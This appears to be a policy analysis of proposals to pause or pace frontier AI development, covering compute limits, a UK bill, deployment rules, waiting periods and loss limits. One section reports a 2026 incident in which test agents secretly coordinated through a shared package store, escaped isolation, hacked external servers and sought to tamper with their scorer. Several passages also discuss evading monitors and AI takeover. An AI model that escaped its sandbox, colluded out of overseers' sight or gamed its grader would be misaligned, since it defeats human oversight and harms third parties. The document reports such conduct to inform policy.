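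To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train with today's methods, and the team can't get more computing power but makes its methods six times as efficient each year. A two-year margin would lower the limit to 10²⁸ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a three-year margin would lower it to about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, the limits would be 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

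Breakout time also depends on more than training compute. A model that is harmless in itself but very good at AI research could help the team finish in one year instead of three. The government would have to prohibit that model, even though it might be far from superintelligent by any of the American definitions.

Regulators would have to estimate both the dangerous level and the time needed to reach it, and companies would no doubt give longer estimates than their critics. But mistakes would do less harm than under a limit set at the dangerous level itself. If regulators believed the margin was three years but it was really 18 months, they would still have some time to discover the error.

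### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government does not support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (The Next Web, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were leaving open narrower measures on national security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

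The campaign group ControlAI wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition does not compare AI with people. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes an almost identical definition from the bill as introduced.

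A definition based on effects leaves out abilities that don't threaten the state. An AI that surpassed every human mathematician would be lawful if it couldn't overcome the British authorities. But a swarm of AI-controlled drones that could defeat the British army might count as a superintelligence, even under an officer's orders. If it did, the Ministry of Defence couldn't build one either, because the ban binds the Crown. Sobel and ControlAI had previously proposed a definition that would probably exclude the swarm. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a superintelligence had to be able to compromise national security "autonomously" and escape human oversight.

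ControlAI would deal with the problem of timing by making recklessness a crime. A developer could be guilty without building a superintelligence if its work carried a substantial risk of helping to produce one and it ignored that risk or unreasonably went ahead. The maximum penalty would be life imprisonment for a person and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

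To judge the risk, courts would look at four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into harmful actions;
- obtaining money or other financial resources;
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. If a developer's work leads to a "material improvement" in one of these skills, the court must presume there was a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer handled the risk badly, but failing to take the precautions ministers prescribe would normally be enough to show this. These precautions would include filtering the training data and not rewarding the skills during training, so developers would at least have instructions to follow before a training run begins.

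An improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity", but the draft doesn't specify a baseline. If the baseline is the best existing model, the bill roughly freezes these skills at their current best level. If it is the same system before training, nearly every new general model improves materially, because it starts with no skills. A start-up could then face the presumption for matching a model that its competitors had sold for years.

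The draft makes it a crime to do work designed to improve a precursor skill, even if no risk is shown, because it treats that work as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Good intentions are no defence. An investment firm whose automated system already trades without human direction could therefore commit an offence that carries a life sentence by training the system to earn more. ControlAI surely didn't intend this, so the definition of financial skills needs a minimum level of general ability or an exemption for narrow systems.

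The ban on automating AI research, which carries the same penalties, may have the most immediate effect on AI companies. It would apply to anyone in Britain who tried to have AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory in London that let agents design and run training experiments overnight would have to stop doing so, however weak its models were. It could continue if a researcher approved each important stage first, but the draft doesn't say how thorough the researcher's review must be.

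## Would a pause apply to models already built or in use?

If governments halted all frontier training tomorrow, companies would still have the models they had already finished. They could go on running and selling them unless the halt also covered deployment. Several proposals do cover it, but "deployment" can mean four different things:

- internal use, by the developer's own staff and systems;
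- limited access, for customers or partners the developer has picked;
- public access, through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers;
- publication of the weights, which lets anyone download the model and run it on their own chips.

A developer that keeps the weights to itself can switch a model off. In July, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an internal research model and closed it to its own researchers (OpenAI, 2026). A developer can also end public access abruptly. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US government order. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to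 suspend access* (Willison, 2026). Presumably it had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign.

Switching a model off doesn't undo what people have already done with it. A hacker who used it to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw, and a rival company that saved a million of its answers can still train on them. If the model's weights were published, its developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

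### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had deployed but would not release to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives this as the main reason for withholding it. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

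By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks. The company had made an early version available internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's infrastructure, its first such review. Early internal versions still took some problematic actions, and using the model exposed problems in Anthropic's safety processes.

Anthropic's wording shows that "release" and "deploy" don't clearly define what a pause would cover. The document announcing its decision not to release the model generally also describes "deploying" the early version for internal use and deciding to "release" the model to a small number of partners. Anthropic could argue that it was already complying with a law that banned only the release of new frontier models, but in February it might have broken a law against deploying them.

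The restriction also applied to one model, not to all models of similar ability. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, by Willison, quotes the company's announcement, which said it eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, and had given its existing partners Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. A ban on releasing only Mythos Preview would have allowed both.

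### What the deployment clauses cover

The table shows how the main proposals treat a model that a company finished training before the halt began.

| Proposal | Already on sale | Finished but not yet released | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Stays on sale, as the institute's FAQ confirmed | Company may release it | Allowed |
| Coordinated pausing | Developers restrict it if it resembles a model that failed safety tests | Developers hold it back if it failed or resembles one that did | Unclear |
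| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Stays unless the agency withdraws it | Needs the agency's approval | Depends on the meaning of "deployment" |
| MIRI's agreement | Stays, on monitored chips | Training limits do not prevent release | Allowed, on monitored chips |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Stays | Company may release it | Allowed |
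| Sanders and Casar's bill | Stays unless it is superintelligent | Needs approval after the pause; unclear during it | Unclear unless it is superintelligent |

PauseAI would allow deployment only after "no dangerous capabilities are present". This wording is difficult to apply to Fable 5, whose safeguards block hacking even though the underlying model may still be capable of it. Fable 5 would probably fail if "present" refers to the underlying model, but might pass if it refers to what customers can get the product to do. Even then, anyone inside the company who can remove the safeguards would have access to a model that may be able to hack. The clause would affect Mythos Preview's partners most, because they wanted the model for its dangerous capability.

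PauseAI also says that the list of dangerous capabilities may change as AI improves. It doesn't say whether an already approved model would have to pass again. PauseAI would also make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. This would affect existing models without any test, and a company might voluntarily withdraw its riskiest model as a result.

Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", so their proposed agreement mostly leaves finished models alone. That would not be enough if one of those models could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of developing better AI. Its use would then have to be controlled, which would require more invasive inspections. In April 2026, Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.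 If governments signed the agreement now, they could not assume that current applications were safe.

The training limits would also let a company with a strong unreleased model publish its weights after the agreement began, and no government could take them back. A temporary ban on publishing the weights of models trained above the limit would close this loophole and be easy to lift later.

Sanders and Casar's bill would first pause development and later require federal approval for deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A company that finished a model before the pause began could argue that releasing it is not development and that the approval process does not exist yet.

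The bill's provisions for removing dangerous capabilities and destroying any superintelligence may also be hard to carry out. Removing a capability usually takes more training, which the pause on development might forbid. Destruction is only possible if the authorities can reach every copy, so it would work for a model on one company's servers but not for published weights. It would also destroy evidence that investigators could use to learn why a system had turned out dangerous. An encrypted copy, like the one OpenAI kept, would preserve that evidence, but someone could steal it.

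### What companies could do during a training halt

A finished model can become more useful, and more dangerous, without another large training run. Its developer can connect it to new tools, write better instructions for it, remove its safeguards, let it reason for longer or run thousands of copies together. None of this counts as training under MIRI's agreement, which defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say a research ban would also need to cover better methods of running models, but the agreement's articles list only research on training methods and chips.

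The agreement also leaves room for tuning. Suppose a company has an old model that uses 200 billion parameters per token. With no approval at all, it could train the model further on D tokens, where:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × D = 10²² FLOP

D ≈ 8.3 × 10⁹ tokens

That is about 8 billion tokens, which is a lot for fine-tuning. A company could use ten times as many with the inspectors' approval. Within these limits, it could probably make a general model much better at programming or hacking, as long as it used known methods.

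Running many copies together may matter more. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that when its agents began sharing discoveries in July, they achieved much more than any one of them might have managed alone. They gained this ability by communicating, without further training, though OpenAI believes earlier training had taught them to collaborate.

### The July 2026 break-in

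A halt on public release leaves the opposite gap, because a laboratory could still train stronger models and use them internally. The July incident began inside a company, with a model the public never had.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they exploited the same system to reach the internet. Between 10 and 12 July, they used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to take control of servers at Hugging Face.

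*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for any task, but they feared that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

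An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, for roughly 5%. METR and Redwood's investigation covered little outside that one week, but OpenAI has said that agents were using such message boards during training from May and kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

A ban on public release would not have applied, because OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. Extending the ban to internal use might not have helped either, because the agents were taking a test and any sensible deployment rule exempts testing. A regulator needs test results before it can decide whether to allow deployment, and PauseAI's agency would have required evaluations of this kind. A proposal that aims to prevent such incidents therefore also needs rules for tests, such as how well a company must isolate the agents and how closely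 it must watch them.

A halt on training could have prevented the break-in only if it had started early enough. The internal model came out of reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI began in May and June. A halt from April would have stopped those runs if they exceeded its compute limit. They may not have, since California's law, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, did not apply to the incident. A halt from 1 July would probably have come too late, because OpenAI would already have had the model. An inspector under MIRI's agreement would have seen chips running an existing AI, which the agreement allows.

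The incident also shows that a model can do harm before it is deployed. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on real computers while it is still being trained. The earliest message that OpenAI has identified dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission. A rule that begins at deployment, however broadly deployment is defined, would start too late to prevent such harm.

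Sanders and Casar cited the break-in as a reason for their bill when they announced it. Their requirement for approval before deployment would not have covered the break-in, but under their summary, the new department would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would include training and tests. That would help only if officials could see the agents' activity for themselves. One team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of those findings. They had the shared store rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

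After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the internal model's weights and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. These steps temporarily restricted both the training of new models and the use of an existing one. Few of the proposals would clearly have required both.

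## Is slowing the frontier the same as pausing it?

By mid-2026, many people at AI companies wanted slower development but did not ask for a pause. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

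A government could grant this request without slowing anyone down, because the signatories asked only for the means to control the pace of development. They did not specify a speed, a starting date or which companies would have to comply. Their request also concerns automated development, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so a slowdown on these terms might not affect a company whose engineers still did that work.

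In June, Anthropic had argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. Scientific American reported that the company gave few specifics. Anthropic cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and said the leading laboratories would need to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe this was a genuine call to slow down. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, observed that a company earning billions of dollars would keep that revenue during a pause. Any pause that stops development but not sales would have this effect, and would favour whichever company has the best product when it starts.

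People who favour pacing disagree on whether it can include a pause. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed", in one country or worldwide. The group lists a pause first among its four options for doing this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

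### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

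He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he believes that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it to make progress on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
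- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who have since begun work. They can report how the company trains its models, but their presence does not slow it down. The second step contains the limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says this step will need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He presumably means competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

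*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a possible federal law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and pace the frontier as a whole.

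The outline, as Lifland quotes it, would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". A company whose training run was blocked would have to stop training, which is hard to reconcile with "does not mean halting". Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but a process doesn't determine how much risk is unacceptable.

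*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so a state such as California could require slower development than Congress did. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

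### How a waiting period slows research

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, the company could keep training, and its researchers could keep using the previous model.

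For this reason a 90-day wait costs much less than 90 days. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, and developing the next model takes longer than the wait. During a wait of W days, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken W ÷ 1.5 days with the new one. The next model is late by:

W − (W ÷ 1.5) = W ÷ 3

A 90-day wait therefore delays the next model by 30 days, and a 14-day wait by less than five. If the new model made research three times as fast, the 90-day wait would delay the next one by 60 days. The rule causes the longest delay when AI is speeding up research the most, which is also when Amodei is most worried.

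These delays add up over several generations of models. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the group generously assumed the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the wait alone would fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

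The word "significantly" could shorten the delay further. If a company improved its model in ten small steps, it might argue that no single step was significant and use each version immediately. To count small steps together, the rule would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The drafters would also have to decide which kinds of help count as improving capabilities. The new model could apparently do safety research from its first day, so someone would again have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

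The AI Futures Project had suggested a simpler and much stricter version in the summer, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research. It would prefer no exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to evade. Under this rule, a company might sell a model to the public months before its own researchers could use it, which the group thinks would help society react in time.

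Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The delay is a pause, though a small one, since one company has stopped one activity for a while. But Anthropic's other research continued, and Lifland's model suggests that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over that research.

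### A limit on loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different kind of limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of the intelligence of AI models comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of text. He wants developers to measure progress by how well their models do this.

The measure is pretraining loss. At each point in a text that the model has not seen before, it gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then:

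loss = average of −ln p

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. One that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2, or a loss of 0.69, means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

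OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one.

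Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, developers could move on to the next limit once they had a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

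He does not say that the first limit should be 0.70, or who would decide whether a milestone had been met. Several of his colleagues said that OpenAI was not making a specific proposal. The idea therefore binds no company, and a company could support it while having a much lower limit in mind than its rivals do.

For a common limit to work, companies would also have to measure loss in the same unit. As Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. The first company divides the page into 1,250 tokens, so its model's average loss is 0.80. The second divides it into 1,500, so its model's average is 0.67. Only the second model has crossed a limit of 0.70, though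 the two are equally good. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The companies would also have to use the same text, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily arrange (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model with a low loss is sure to be fairly capable, but one with a higher loss may have learned a great deal in reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

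A limit on loss can miss large gains in capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored below o3. Barring models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

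Kaplan also thinks companies could get around the limit with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text with a Z in it, though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. For example, if the test text were computer code, as OpenAI's is, a company could leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards. Under this limit, companies would have an incentive to make their models look worse than they are, the reverse of their incentive on ordinary benchmarks.

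His remaining objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence suggests that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

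Kaplan would therefore track not only loss but also a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. These measures cover much more of what people fear, but they bring back the problems of a capability test. Developers can estimate loss before a large run by training smaller models, but they can't test whether a model evades monitoring until it exists.

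Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still think a loss limit would do some good, because it would slow one source of progress and developers could add rules for the others later. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the limit, which companies could store up and use in a large run once it ended. If methods improved sixfold a year, a company could start its next run after a two-year limit with methods 36 times as efficient. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, added that if China stole these methods, the pause would probably end suddenly.

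### Pause first, or pace first?

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that building it safely is possible. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that building it safely wasn't possible, "we would stop".

The worry that authoritarian states would get ahead applies only to a pause by democracies alone. If China verifiably stopped too, it would not get ahead. Amodei considers such an agreement infeasible, but his own third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Pacing by democracies alone carries a milder form of the same danger. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. The size of that lead limits how long either a slowdown or a pause could last.

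Lifland thinks the lead is far too short. He believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, while Amodei writes as if the right choices at home could achieve most of that reduction. Lifland therefore wants companies to pause research and development before any deal exists, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. Manheim also thinks developers should begin by stopping all training until they have agreed on rules.

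The deal Lifland wants would resemble either MIRI's agreement, which his group calls Plan S, or the group's own Plan A, an international effort to pace the frontier as part of a broader set of policies. Plan B applies if negotiations fail. The AI Futures Project originally put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its summer proposals suggested that the United States could start alone. It argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer good methods to steal.

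The group's summer proposals explain how a government could enforce the initial pause. Companies could use their computing power only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. They could not train on what their models wrote for customers or buy AI-generated data from anyone else. This would leave no computing power for frontier training, and inspectors would not have to decide which research improves capabilities. But companies could prepare training data before the rule began, and people could still think of ways to run existing models more efficiently. The pause would end when the government had rules that let training resume, whether or not anyone had made AI safer.

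The next rule might require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. To stop companies from disguising capability research as safety research, the government would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that cheated would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. But a company may not want to test safety methods on its best models if it then has to publish details of how those models work. The group would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it if the system worked.

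Larsen and Dean offer a less drastic version, the 15% cap on computing power for capabilities. They think it might gain a year, which is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use that year to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or Plan S.

### When a speed limit becomes a pause

None of these limits is law yet, and only Anthropic has adopted any of them.

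| Measure | Number | Who follows it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | Anthropic, voluntarily | Using a new frontier model to improve the next one |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Anthropic, voluntarily | Pretraining its next model |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60 to 90 days at first | Nobody yet | Using a new frontier model to improve the next one |
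| Pachocki's common limits | Not set | Nobody yet | Pretraining beyond the limit |
| AI Futures Project's temporary pause | 100% of computing power for customers | Nobody yet | Frontier training |

A waiting period or a cap on research computing limits the rate of progress. AI keeps improving even if safety research achieves nothing, because the next step requires only time. Under Pachocki's limits, by contrast, a company that reaches one must stop improving its pretraining until someone meets the milestone, however long that takes. If nobody ever invents a good successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the limit becomes a permanent ban on better pretraining.

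When the pause begins depends on where the limit is set. If developers set it at a loss of 0.70 while the best model is at 0.75, everyone can continue until the leader reaches 0.70. This resembles Alexander's "surgical pause", except that the trigger is loss rather than a judgement that danger is near. Companies further behind could continue until they reached the limit too.

A limit on loss alone would pause pretraining progress but probably not AI progress. Even at the limit, other kinds of progress would continue, as they did at OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3. Adding a limit on abilities after training, as Kaplan's measures would allow, could pause both.

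A rate limit can also become a pause if it is strict enough. If companies could use 5% of computing power for capabilities, they would still improve their models slowly. The AI Futures Project's first option leaves no computing power for capabilities, which stops frontier training. Similarly, if an agency could extend Amodei's waiting period without limit, it could keep new models out of AI research for years, although companies could still train and sell them.

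The AI Futures Project's fourth option would limit risk directly. Outside assessors might require each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Companies with safe enough methods could develop AI as fast as they liked, while any company that could not get below the limit would have to stop. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and it is very permissive, since three companies that each ran that risk every month for 17 months would together have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe.

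Amodei's position is closest to this last kind of limit. Lifland quotes him as favouring "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Blocking training on those terms is a pause with a safety condition. Lifland wants the halt to start now and would let development resume if a deal with China proved impossible. Amodei would let development continue until a model reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, then stop it until they were in place.
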